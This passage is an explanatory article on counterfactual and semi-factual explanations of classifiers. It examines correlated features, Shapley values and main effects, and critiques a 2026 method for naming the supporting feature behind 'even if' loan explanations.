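# Supporting features in explanations: when a generated example stays in its class because of something the explanation leaves out

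## Generated examples, correlated features and the problem they pose

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as loan applications into "accept" and "refuse" or photographs into "duck" and "goose". Each property of the input that the program receives, such as an applicant's income or the brightness of one pixel, is a feature. Engineers usually build a classifier by training a model rather than writing its rule by hand. They adjust the model's internal numbers until its answers match the known answers on a large collection of past cases. The data distribution describes how often the real-world process that produced those cases yields each combination of feature values.

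Some combinations of feature values are common and others hardly ever occur. Tall people tend to weigh more than short people, so height and weight are correlated, which means that knowing one changes what to expect of the other. (Statisticians often reserve "correlation" for straight-line relations and use "dependence" for the general case, but for two yes/no features the terms are equivalent.) An adult two metres tall who weighs thirty kilograms is out of distribution, meaning that the process behind the data would almost never produce such an input.

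A modern classifier can contain millions of internal numbers, and reading them explains very little. Many explanation methods therefore change the input and record what the classifier then decides. The changed input is a generated example, which nobody observed. The explanation method made it by editing a real input or using a generative model (a model that produces new pictures, texts or records). The target class is the class the example belongs to according to the explanation.

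### "If only" and "even if"

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed one such method for people subject to automated decisions. A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that receives a different decision. For example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000, and the applicant learns that the bank would have agreed if the income had been £45,000. Their definition includes the condition that "all other variables had remained constant", and they preferred the smallest change that alters the decision. They wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time.

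European law has since moved closer to their position. In *Automated credit assessment* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit score. The court held that it could be appropriate to tell such a person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. That information depends heavily on what happens to the rest of the data while one item varies.

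The usual way to find a counterfactual is a search. Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, give its common form. For a real input $x$, a model $f$ and a desired answer $y'$, the search looks for the input $\tilde{x}$ that minimises

$$\|y' - f(\tilde{x})\|^2 + \gamma\,\|x - \tilde{x}\|^2 .$$

The left-hand term penalises a wrong answer, the right-hand term penalises distance from the original, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. Neither term contains the data distribution. Williams and colleagues analysed a linear model with normally distributed inputs and found that the counterfactuals can lie entirely in regions where real data almost never occur.

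A semi-factual explanation is a changed input that receives the same decision. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (Aryal and Keane, 2026; XAI is short for explainable AI) gives the example of an unsuccessful applicant for $70,000 who is told that they would have been refused even if they had asked for $10,000. Under the paper's definition, the generated example must get the same prediction as the original, differ from it on one chosen feature (or as few as possible), stay close to it on all the others, and be plausible, meaning that it fits the distribution of the real data by some stated measure. A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change that flips the decision, while a semi-factual search usually looks for the largest change that leaves the decision the same.

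The key feature is the one an explanation deliberately changes, such as the amount in the loan example. If the bank would turn down even $10,000, something else must be keeping the application in the "refuse" class, perhaps a poor credit score. A supporting feature is any other feature that the generated example's place in the target class depends on. Aryal and Keane call it a "hidden feature" because ordinary semi-factuals leave it out, and they built a method that includes it.

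It is not fully settled whether a semi-factual may rely on such a feature. In their 2023 survey, *"Even if" Explanations*, Aryal and Keane asked that other things be verifiably equal, so that the unchanged outcome would not depend on subtle interactions with other variables. In their 2026 paper, they take nearly the opposite position, that people who hear "even if" do not assume that other things are equal and start looking for the other factor. Part of the trouble is that "other things being equal" can mean either that the other features kept their values or that they had no part in the result. In the loan example, other things were equal only in the first sense, because the credit score kept its value but decided the result.

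### Four rules that no real input can tell apart

The smallest case in which this becomes a real problem has two yes/no features, A and B, which always agree. Both are 1 in half of the data and 0 in the other half. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses these data with a model that returns the value of A. Three other rules fit the data equally well: return B, return 1 if A and B are both 1, or return 1 if at least one of them is.

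| Input (A, B) | Share of the data | A alone | B alone | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | one half | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | one half | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | none | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The four rules give the same answer on every real input, because every real input is either (1, 1) or (0, 0). Neither collecting more records nor measuring accuracy on them would distinguish the rules.

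Changing the key feature A to 0 in the real input (1, 1) generates the example (0, 1). The classifiers agree on every real case but not on this example, so the same edit leads to opposite explanations. Under "B alone" and "A or B", the example stays in class 1, which gives the semi-factual "Even if A had been 0, the answer would still have been 1." Under "A alone" and "A and B", it moves to class 0, which gives the counterfactual "If only A had been 0, the answer would have been 0."

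Under the two rules that keep (0, 1) in class 1, B is the supporting feature. Changing B as well confirms this, because both rules return 0 for (0, 0), so the example's place in class 1 did depend on B being 1. The rules differ in that A never affects the class under "B alone" but does under "A or B" when B is 0. This difference shows only in the other missing input, (1, 0), where "B alone" returns 0 and "A or B" returns 1. A person who hears "even if A had been 0" cannot tell from that sentence which rule applies.

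Only these four rules fit the data. Two yes/no features allow four inputs. The data fix the answer for two of them, and either answer is possible for each of the other two. The number of rules that fit grows very quickly as features are added. With ten yes/no features that always agree, the data contain 2 of 1,024 possible inputs, so $2^{1022}$ different rules fit them perfectly.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) make the corresponding argument for numerical features in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*. When $n$ features vary in only $d$ independent directions, real inputs satisfy $n - d$ equations and so lie on a surface, the data manifold, within the space of all inputs. Each equation can be written as a quantity that equals zero on real inputs, so adding that quantity to the model's input doesn't change its predictions on them. In the toy data the quantity is A − B,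 and subtracting it from the input of the rule "A alone" gives the rule "B alone".

Trained models show the same thing in a milder form. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The penalised network gave the same prediction as the original on 98.5 per cent of the data. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that explanations credited different features for models with identical predictions in more than a third of cases, and that tree-based models differed systematically from linear ones. The explanations came from SHAP and LIME, two popular tools that query models on altered inputs, so the figure reflects the tools as well as the models.

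### Asking a model about inputs it never met

So only unusual inputs can distinguish between the rules. But nobody has checked a trained model's answers to such inputs against data, because training reduces errors on the cases in the collection, which contains no inputs of this kind.

Suppose two engineers train models on the toy data. One trains a decision tree, which splits cases on one feature at a time. The tree needs only one split, and A and B work equally well, so it uses A alone or B alone depending on how the software breaks ties. The other trains a standard logistic regression, which weighs the features and adds them up. It treats A and B alike and puts (0, 1) exactly on the boundary between the classes. Each model gives a definite answer at (0, 1), but that answer comes from the tie-breaking or the symmetry of the method, not from anything in the world that A and B describe.

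Standard counterfactual searches can return inputs that never occur in the data. Under "A alone", a search for the smallest change that takes (1, 1) to class 0 returns (0, 1), which needs one change, rather than the real input (0, 0), which needs two. The same problem arises under "B alone" and "A and B". Only "A or B" makes the search return a real combination. Requiring plausible inputs does not solve the problem, because on these data every edit to a single feature produces an impossible record. Real correlations are seldom perfect, so an edited input is usually rare to some degree, and someone has to decide how rare an acceptable input can be.

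Researchers disagree about what to do. Frye and colleagues regard a model's behaviour away from the data as uncontrolled and advise against building explanations on it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) is stricter, and treats a changed input that leaves the data manifold as an adversarial example, which exploits a quirk of the network, rather than a counterfactual. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (a group of models with similar predictions), turn the idea into a principle for judging explanations. If two models differ only away from the data, their explanations should be alike.

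Suppose A records an applicant's sex and B is another feature that always matches it. If a bank switches from a formula that uses only A to one that uses only B, it removes sex from the formula but every decision stays the same. An explanation that describes the new formula as non-discriminatory because it no longer uses A is therefore wrong.

All four rules must then receive the same explanation, which is useless for some purposes. Janzing and colleagues argue instead that a program's inputs cause its output, however the things those inputs describe are related, and that anyone can set the inputs to any values and run the program. They therefore give no credit to a feature that the program ignores, however well it predicts the output. An engineer who expects A and B to differ in some cases next year, because a form has changed or the product is moving to another country, also needs to know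 what the model does at (0, 1).

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice depends on the purpose. An applicant rejected by a bank needs to know about that bank's model. A biologist who trains a model on gene activity to learn which genes affect a drug response cares little about the particular model and wants credit shared among all the informative genes. This seems right, but it does not make the model's answer at (0, 1) any better tested, and an applicant who acts on that answer still bears the risk.

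### The Shapley value

Many explanation methods assign each feature a share of the prediction instead of changing one feature and reporting the resulting decision. The most common such share is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Olsen and Christensen (2026) describe its modern use in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, where the features are the players and the prediction is the total divided among them.

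Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ features of an input $x$. For any subset $S$, let $v(S)$ be the model's average prediction when only the features in $S$ have been revealed. The Shapley value of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in the average prediction when feature $j$ joins those already revealed. The fraction in front, as Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain, is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$ when all $n$ features arrive in random order. The whole sum is therefore the average change that $j$ makes over all possible orders. With two features there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to

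$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{A\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{B\})\bigr].$$

The values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction:

$$\sum_{j \in N} \phi_j = v(N) - v(\varnothing) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

This is because, when the changes along any single order are added up, the intermediate amounts cancel and leave $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. Here $v(\varnothing)$ is the average prediction, the best description when nothing is known, and $v(N)$ is the model's actual answer when everything is known. Since the total is the same for every order, it is also the same for the average over orders. In the toy data the average prediction is ½ under all four rules, so for the real input (1, 1) the values of A and B must add up to ½ whichever rule the model follows. How that half divides between A and B can depend on the rule and on what "revealed"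 means.

Shapley proved that only this way of sharing has the adding-up property and three others: players who contribute equally get equal shares, players who never change the total get nothing, and shares add when games are added. The theorem does not specify $v$, and a model needs a complete input, so software has to fill in the unrevealed features. Marginal filling draws their values from the data regardless of the revealed ones, while conditional filling draws them according to how often they occur with the revealed ones.

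The marginal and conditional versions agree when features are independent, and researchers have not settled on either. Olsen and Christensen describe the conditional version as the standard one. But according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used software default to the marginal version, which runs the model on out-of-distribution inputs whenever features depend on one another. Readers of a report that gives Shapley values therefore need to know how the missing features were filled in.

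### Where a dependence can lie

When B, a feature the explanation leaves out, keeps or seems to keep a generated example in its class, the cause can be the data, the model or the tool that generated the example.

A dependence between features in the data does not show which of them the model uses. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health records to predict whether a person would die within five years. The model received age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. It therefore cannot depend on body mass index, yet body mass index still carries information about the model's output because it is correlated with features that the model does receive.

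A model's dependence on a feature comes from its rule, not from correlations in the data. Under the rule "A or B", the output at A = 0 depends on B even if A and B are unrelated. If they were independent and each was 1 half the time, a quarter of all real inputs would be (0, 1), and anyone could check how the model does on them. B would still be a supporting feature, but there would be no dilemma. The dilemma arises only when the model uses B and B rarely differs from A in the data.

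The tool that generates the examples can add a dependence of its own. If a generative model trained on the toy data is used to turn (1, 1) into a record with A = 0, it will probably return (0, 0), because (0, 1) never appeared in its training data. All four rules output 0 for this record, and the resulting explanation is that changing A flipped the decision. That is false for the rule "B alone", where the decision flipped because the tool also changed B. A tool that respects the correlations avoids impossible inputs, but it can credit the key feature with an effect that came from a correlated one. Ignoring the correlations limits the edit to the intended feature, but the model must then classify inputs unlike any in its training data.

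The tool used to generate examples can change the explanation. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) looked for the regions of a photograph on which a classifier relies by replacing the rest of the picture and checking whether the classifier still recognised the object. With the same classifier, they found different regions depending on whether the replacement was blur, random colour, average colour or patches that a generative model painted to match the surroundings. Over 1,971 photographs, the best generative model left the smallest share of the highlighted area outside the box people had drawn around the object.

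Chang and colleagues read this as a sign of fewer artefacts, and it may well be one. But the box marks where the object is, and a classifier may use the background. Rawal and colleagues object to this kind of test because an explanation scores well for pointing at the right part of the picture whether or not the model used it.

A side effect is easy to catch in a table of named features, because anyone can compare the generated record with the original column by column. A photograph or a paragraph of text has no such columns, so somebody must first decide what to compare.

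## The loan that could have been larger: naming the feature behind an "even if" explanation

Supporting features are easy to see in a loan application because it is a short record with named columns. Aryal and Keane introduced their 2026 method with three invented customers of one bank. John has a credit score of 700 and asks for $17,000, and the bank agrees. Mary has a score of 300 and asks for $70,000, and the bank refuses. Mark has a score of 550 and gets the $20,000 he asks for, but wonders whether he could have borrowed more. The semi-factual answer is that even if he had asked for $65,000, the bank would still have agreed. At $70,000 it would have refused him, as it refused Mary.

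The answer is true and Mark can use it, but it is incomplete because it may hold only for people with a score like his. If he passes it on to Mary, she may apply for $65,000 and be rejected again. Mark also can't tell from the answer that he could lose the offer if his score drops before he applies.

Aryal and Keane's remedy is to add a clause, telling Mark he would get the $65,000 "as you have a fair credit score". The loan amount is the key feature and the credit score is the supporting one. But the clause adds the claim that the model's decision at $65,000 depends on the score. That claim can be false even when the semi-factual without the clause is true, so it needs its own evidence.

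### What people infer from "even if"

Psychologists studied "even if" sentences before researchers used them to explain software. In *Semifactual "even if" thinking*, McCloy and Byrne (2002) asked 367 students in Dublin to imagine being a sprinter who hurts an ankle the day before an Olympic race. The sprinter chooses a well-known painkiller with side effects over a newer drug, feels sick and drowsy, and misses a bronze medal by a tenth of a second. The students then rated, from 1 to 9, how far the choice of drug had led to the failure.

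Some students first completed a thought beginning "even if". They gave an average rating of 4.82, compared with 5.67 for students who had no such task. Students who completed an "if only" thought averaged 5.23, which did not differ reliably from either group. So in this experiment, "even if" thoughts made the choice look less like a cause, but "if only" thoughts did not reliably change how causal it looked.

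The story also had different endings. The rating averaged 4.26 when students read that athletes on the newer drug had suffered the same side effects, 5.25 when they read nothing about other athletes, and 6.23 when they read that the newer drug had caused no side effects. A bank's explanation is closer to this part of the experiment, because the bank gives the customer the alternative. Mark will probably conclude that the loan amount matters less than he had thought, which is only partly right, since the bank would have refused him if he had asked for another $5,000.

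McCloy and Byrne propose that people keep two possibilities in mind, the real one and the imagined one. Both end the same way, so the outcome seems not to depend on what changed. In *Semifactual*, a commentary on Byrne's work, Handley and Feeney (2007) accepted that this account fits the data on how people reason but objected that it does not explain how people arrive at the two possibilities.

Aryal and Keane (2026) think that "even if" leads people to look for the factor that did matter. This is plausible, but McCloy and Byrne did not test it, because they asked how much the drug had mattered and not what else had mattered.

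In 2023, Aryal and Keane ruled out interactions between features on grounds of fairness. In 2026, they looked for those interactions and reported finding them in about nine out of ten of their best semi-factuals. If that finding is right, most good semi-factuals fail the 2023 requirement that other things be equal. The two positions can be reconciled by requiring whoever gives the explanation to show which other feature is involved and name it, instead of showing that none is. This seems the better rule, but its value depends on how well the method picks the feature.

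### From retrieved cases to a search

Researchers don't agree on an exact definition of a good semi-factual. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) notes that any definition has to balance changing the input as much as possible against changing as few features as possible.

The early methods chose explanations from stored cases. KLEOR (Knowledge-Light Explanation-Oriented Retrieval), from 2006, finds the most similar past case that received the other decision, then returns the past case closest to it that received the same decision as the customer. Aryal and Keane's 2023 method, Most Distant Neighbor, returns a past case with the same decision that shares many features with the customer's but has an extreme value on one. Both methods return real records, so the combinations of features certainly occur, but other features usually differ as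 well. In three of the seven datasets tested in 2023, every Most Distant Neighbor explanation differed from the original case on at least three features. "Even if you had asked for more" is then a poor description of what changed, because it leaves out the other features.

Aryal and Keane (2024), in *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys*, gave more weight to changing few features and compared eight methods on seven datasets. The methods included PIECE and S-GEN, which generate new records. The results suggested that the best semi-factuals do not need a counterfactual as a guide. The Informative Semi-Factual method also names a supporting feature, which none of the eight methods does.

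The method starts from the customer's record $x_q$ and one chosen key feature $k$. It searches for a record $x$ that does well on two objectives at once:

$$\text{maximise } |x^k - x_q^k| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{minimise } \sum_{i \neq k} |x^i - x_q^i| .$$

The first changes the key feature as much as possible, and the second keeps everything else close to its original value, though not necessarily identical.

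The search requires the model to put $x$ in the same class as $x_q$, and $x$ must be plausible. To measure plausibility, Aryal and Keane fitted a Gaussian copula to the data. This statistical model describes the spread of each feature separately, then links the features through correlations between normally distributed scores, one for each feature. It gives every record a probability density, and the logarithm of that density must lie within 1.5 standard deviations of the average for the data. Because the density is a single measure of the whole record, typical values elsewhere can make up for an unusual pair of values.

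The search uses a genetic algorithm called NSGA-II. It starts with 50 random records. In each of 100 rounds, it combines and alters them, favouring those that no other candidate beats on both objectives. It returns a set of candidates with different trade-offs. Some change the key feature a lot and the other features a little, while others do the reverse.

The method then looks for the supporting feature. For each candidate $x_{\text{sf}}$, it creates ten intermediate records on the straight line between the original and the candidate:

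$$x(t) = (1-t)\,x_q + t\,x_{\text{sf}}, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1 .$$

In Mark's case these would be applications for steadily larger amounts. At each step the software calculates how much every feature contributes to the model's output. The model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

The contribution is not the ordinary Shapley value but a part of it. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, split each Shapley value into a main effect and a set of interactions with other features. For features $j$ and $i$, the interaction measures how much the effect of $j$ on the output changes when $i$ is known too. Each of the two receives half of it, written $\Phi_{j,i}$. The main effect is what is left of the Shapley value $\phi_j$:

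$$\Phi_{j,j} = \phi_j - \sum_{i \neq j} \Phi_{j,i} .$$

These numbers form a square table, with the main effects on the diagonal. Aryal and Keane chose the diagonal to follow each feature's influence separately.

The last step is a test for trend. For each feature, the software compares the main effects at every pair of steps and computes Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that rise} - \text{pairs that fall}}{\text{all pairs}} .$$

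Tau is 1 if the main effect rises at every step and −1 if it falls at every step. The key feature's tau must be below −0.3. Ten steps give 45 pairs, so if there are no ties, the main effect must fall in at least 30 of them. The method picks the candidate whose key feature has the lowest tau. Of the remaining features, it names the one with the highest tau as the supporting feature. The method repeats this with each feature of the record as the key feature and uses the best result as the explanation.

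### The seesaw and the user studies

Aryal and Keane look for a pattern they call a seesaw. As the loan amount grows, its contribution to "accept" falls, and the contribution of the credit score rises although the score stays at 550. They first checked whether existing semi-factuals show this pattern. They took a sample of 10,300 explanations that had scored best on the usual measures from the output of the eight earlier methods on seven datasets. The seesaw appeared in 9,175 of them, or 89 per cent, and the share ranged only from 86 to 92 per cent between datasets.

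Aryal and Keane do not report how often the seesaw occurs in ordinary same-class changes, either ones chosen at random or ones that score badly. Without that rate, we can't tell whether the seesaw is specific to good semi-factuals or occurs with almost any large change.

They then ran the new method on 38,223 queries from five datasets. On four of the five, almost all of its semi-factuals showed the seesaw, a higher share than for the best earlier method. But the new method selects its explanations for this property, so a high rate shows mainly that the selection works. A second experiment used four standard measures: distance from the original, number of features changed, closeness to real records, and closeness to the original class rather than the other one. The new method scored best on number of features changed and closeness to the original class for every dataset, and on the other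 two measures for most. None of the four depends on which supporting feature the method names, so the scores would be the same if it named one at random.

Two user studies followed, each with 15 people. In the first, every participant read 32 loan scenarios and chose the more useful of two pieces of feedback, one with the supporting feature and one without. They preferred the feedback with the feature in 69 per cent of choices about accepted loans and 80 per cent of choices about refused ones. The second study did not test the effect of including the supporting feature, because it left the feature out of all the feedback. It compared semi-factuals that the method rated good with ones it rated bad, and people preferred the good ones 69 and 81 per cent of the time.

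Fifteen participants is a small sample, and the reported significance level of below 0.0001 seems to treat the 240 choices for each loan outcome as if 240 different people had made them. Even so, a four-to-one preference when the loan was refused is unlikely to be an accident. The reason for the preference is less clear. Participants saw a customer's details and two sentences but had no access to the model, so they could not know whether the named feature made any difference to it. Perhaps people like any explanation with a "because" in it. A third version that named an irrelevant feature would have shown whether they can tell it from a relevant one.

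In one scenario, Cora, aged 57, asks for $14,318 and the bank refuses. In the fuller feedback, she reads that the bank would have refused even $1,397, because her age is 57. She would take this to mean that the bank turned her down for her age. If the model would have refused the smaller loan at any age, the explanation is false about something rather serious, even if people find it useful and like it.

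### When one share falls, another has to rise

Aryal and Keane do not examine whether a seesaw is good evidence that the model depends on the named feature. The separate analysis below applies the published formulas to the toy data from the previous section, where A and B always agree.

The rule "A or B" is the closest match to Mark's story. A means a modest loan and B a good score, and either is enough for the bank to accept. Mark starts at (1, 1) and the semi-factual moves him to (0, 1). With marginal filling, the average prediction $v(\varnothing)$ is ½. At (1, 1), knowing either feature determines the prediction, so $v(\{A\})$ and $v(\{B\})$ are both 1, and each feature has a Shapley value of 0.25. At (0, 1), knowing A alone no longer determines the prediction, so $v(\{A\})$ drops to ½. The Shapley value of A falls to 0 and that of B rises to 0.5.

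This is the seesaw. As before, the Shapley values must add up to ½, since the prediction is 1 at both points, so we know before looking at the model that whatever A loses must go to other features. With two features, that can only be B, but with twenty, the rise could go to any of the other nineteen or be spread thinly among them.

A random forest outputs a probability, which can fall towards the decision boundary without changing the class. That fall can account for part of the key feature's lost contribution, so other features need not offset all of it. The guarantee is therefore strict only when the output stays the same. But a semi-factual that keeps the output nearly constant, which is the most convincing kind, comes close to guaranteeing that other features' contributions rise as the key feature's falls.

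### Why the main effect misses a partner

The argument about totals applies to full Shapley values, but the method uses main effects, which give a stranger result. For "A or B", the interaction between the two features totals −0.5 at (1, 1), because each makes the other unnecessary, and each feature gets half of it. The main effect of B is its Shapley value minus its share of the interaction, or 0.25 − (−0.25) = 0.5. At (0, 1) the interaction is 0, so the main effect of B is its whole Shapley value, which is also 0.5. When A changes from 1 to 0, its main effect drops from 0.5 to 0, while B's stays at 0.5, even though B is now the only feature keeping the example in its class.

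This holds well beyond the toy data, and the derivation is short. Divide the prediction into parts, one for each group of features. The part $g(G)$ is what appears only when every feature in the group $G$ is known. For a single feature and for a pair,

$$g(\{A\}) = v(\{A\}) - v(\varnothing), \qquad g(\{A,B\}) = v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\}) + v(\varnothing),$$

and in general $v(S)$ equals $v(\varnothing)$ plus the parts of all the groups inside $S$. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that such a division always exists when $v(S)$ depends only on the values of the features in $S$. Each part $g(G)$ then depends only on the values of the features in $G$.

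Let $G$ be a group of $s$ features that includes $j$. The features arrive in random order, and the part $g(G)$ appears when the last member of the group arrives. Each member is equally likely to be last, so this adds $g(G)/s$ to each member's Shapley value.

For the interaction between $j$ and another member $i$, the two arrive together as a single block. The part $g(G)$ counts towards their interaction if the other $s-2$ members arrive before the block. The block comes last among these $s-1$ items with probability $1/(s-1)$, so the expected contribution is $g(G)/(s-1)$. Feature $j$ receives half of this, $g(G)/(2(s-1))$.

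The group contains $s-1$ possible partners for $j$. Taking away the interactions with all of them removes $(s-1) \times g(G)/(2(s-1))$, or exactly half of $g(G)$, whatever the size of the group. What remains in the main effect is $\frac{1}{s} - \frac{1}{2}$ of it. For a pair that is zero. Hence

$$\Phi_{j,j} = g(\{j\}) + \sum_{G \ni j,\; |G| \ge 3} \left(\frac{1}{|G|} - \frac{1}{2}\right) g(G) .$$

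When only the key feature changes, the part $g(\{j\})$ for any other feature $j$ does not change, because it depends on feature $j$ alone. The pairs have dropped out, so the main effect of an unchanged feature can change only through groups of three or more features that contain both it and the key feature.

This undercuts the example that motivates the method. If the bank's model used only the loan amount and the credit score, the main effect of the score would be flat from $20,000 to $65,000. The measure meant to find supporting features misses one that works with the key feature as a pair, which is how Aryal and Keane tell Mark's story.

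The weights in the formula are also negative, at −1/6 for a group of three and −1/4 for a group of four. A rising main effect can therefore mean that an interaction among three or more features is weakening. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) warns that main effects computed by this kind of subtraction can have the wrong sign. Suppose a model outputs the sum of three features plus 12 times their product. Each feature equals 1 and counts as 0 when unknown. Each feature can only raise the output, but the formula gives it a main effect of 1 − 12/6 = −1.

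If the toy data has a third feature, C, that always agrees with the other two, the measure can point to a feature that the example does not need.

| Rule, with A going from 1 to 0 | Main effect of A | Main effect of B | Does changing B as well flip the class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.50 → 0 | 0.50 → 0.50 | yes |
| B alone | 0 → 0 | 0.50 → 0.50 | yes |
| A or B or C | 0.42 → 0 | 0.42 → 0.50 | no |

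B is decisive under the first two rules, and its main effect stays flat. Under the third, the main effects of B and C rise by the same amount. The seesaw appears, and the method would name one of the two features. But the example would stay in its class without that feature, because the other would still keep it there.

The observed seesaws are still real. Random forests combine many features at once, and Bordt and von Luxburg found very high degrees of interaction in a forest trained on census data, so main effects in such models do move. Some of the movement may come from how the software fills in unknown features. With marginal filling, a model without three-way interactions has no parts for groups of three features. With conditional filling, this is certain only if the features are independent. Whatever the source, a moving main effect reflects a small fraction of the larger interactions,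 with the sign reversed.

The main effect of an "unchanged" feature can also rise for the simpler reason that the feature changed. The search keeps the other features close to their original values but doesn't fix them. If it nudges Mark's score from 550 to 556, the intermediate records raise the score in equal steps, and $g(\{j\})$ can rise with it. The explanation would then credit a score of 550 with support that came from 556. The problem is likely to be larger in the sample of 10,300, since some of the earlier methods change several features at a time, as the tests of Most Distant Neighbor showed. Restoring every feature but the key one to its original value and checking the class again would rule this out.

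### A steady trend need not be a large one

Aryal and Keane define the strength of a trend as an integral of its rate of change from the original to the semi-factual. This equals the contribution at the semi-factual minus the contribution at the original. The software computes Kendall's tau instead, and the two measures can differ greatly.

Suppose one feature's main effect rises from 0.300 to 0.309 in steps of 0.001. Every pair rises, so its tau is 1. Another feature's main effect falls from 0.30 to 0.26 in steps of 0.01, jumps to 0.60, then falls to 0.56 in steps of the same size. It has gained 0.26, almost thirty times as much as the first, but only 25 of its 45 pairs rise, so its tau is 0.11. The method would name the first feature. Such jumps are normal in a random forest, because each tree's output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold.

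The method also sets no minimum for the supporting feature. The key feature has to pass the −0.3 threshold, but the supporting feature only needs the largest trend among the remaining features, and there are often many of them. If each were independently equally likely to trend up or down, the chance that none trended up would be 1 in 16 with four remaining features and about 1 in 500,000 with nineteen. Real main effects are not random in this way, and some will not move at all. Still, the largest of many trends will usually be positive whether or not any of the features matters, which makes the 89 per cent less impressive.

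### Changing the feature that the explanation names

A more direct test is to keep Mark's application at $65,000, lower his credit score towards Mary's 300, and see whether the model refuses him. This changes the named feature in the same way that the semi-factual changed the key feature. If the model refuses him, his acceptance depended on his credit score, so the score is a supporting feature. If it accepts him at every score that real customers have, the added clause is wrong or at least incomplete.

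Running the same test at $20,000 shows whether the dependence is new. If the lower score flips the decision at $65,000 but not at $20,000, the score became decisive because the loan grew. If it flips both, the score was already decisive at $20,000. In the toy data, this separates "A or B" from "B alone", which the semi-factual sentence could not do. The test at (1, 1) is less safe than the one at (0, 1) because changing B there gives (1, 0), which never occurs. Changing B at (0, 1) gives (0, 0), a real input on which the model's answer was checked during training.

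*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) had already defined "even if … because …" statements exactly for classifiers with yes/no features. In one of its examples, a college admits applicants who pass an entrance exam and meet at least one of four conditions: having applied before, good grades, work experience or a rich home town. Susan is a first-time applicant who passed the exam, has good grades and comes from a rich town, but has no work experience. The college would admit her even if she did not have good grades, because she passed the exam and comes from a rich town.

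They define "because" strictly. After the change, the named characteristics must guarantee the decision whatever the values of the others, each must be needed for that guarantee, and no other set may meet both conditions. They prove that losing any one of those characteristics then flips the decision, so a correct statement of this kind always passes the test. Sometimes no such statement exists. Under "A or B or C", once A is 0, B and C are each enough on their own, so neither is the only reason for the decision. The Informative Semi-Factual method cannot report this because it always names exactly one feature. A flip test that changed only one feature at a time would also miss it, and would need to change pairs of features too.

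The strict approach also has drawbacks. It requires the classifier as a logical circuit, which is not available for every model, and its guarantees cover all inputs, including impossible ones. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) considers only inputs that can occur. On the toy data, all four rules then have the same two reasons for the decision at (1, 1), A alone and B alone. The question of whether the decision would hold "even if A had been 0" has no answer under this approach, because (0, 1) is not an allowed input.

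For models that give probabilities, the size of the change is more informative than whether the class flips. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, defines a feature's in-context effect as the average change in the output when that feature is replaced with values drawn from the training data and the rest of the record stays the same. As A goes from 1 to 0 in the table, the in-context effect of B rises from 0 to 0.5 under "A or B", stays at 0.5 under "B alone", and stays at 0 under "A or B or C". All three results are correct, and the first shows the rise that the main effect did not show.

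Looking at interactions instead of main effects would not be enough. Using independent features, Oh compares an "or" rule when both features are on with an "and" rule when only one is. The interaction is −0.25 in both cases, although the features can substitute for each other in the first, while one blocks the other's effect in the second. On trained models, classifying the cases by only the feature's own effect and the interaction never distinguished them. Oh's method, which also measures the effect of the remaining features without the one in question, identified them correctly about three times in four. Its replacement values can produce unrealistic records when features are correlated, so the result still needs a plausibility check.

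The basic test takes very little computation for a single customer. The bank can run Cora's application at $1,397 through the model with each age found among its customers and check whether the refusal ever turns into an acceptance. If it never does, "because your age is 57" should not be in her letter.

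## Two generators that move correlated features together: PIECE and S-GEN

The Informative Semi-Factual method identifies the supporting feature and keeps it close to its original value. PIECE and S-GEN, two of the methods that Aryal and Keane compared it with, let other features change along with the key feature so that the generated example stays realistic. PIECE was designed for images and determines what else should change using statistics of the classifier's inner workings and an image-generating network. S-GEN works on records such as loan applications and can use a causal model to determine what else should change.

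### PIECE: pushing a 9 towards a 4

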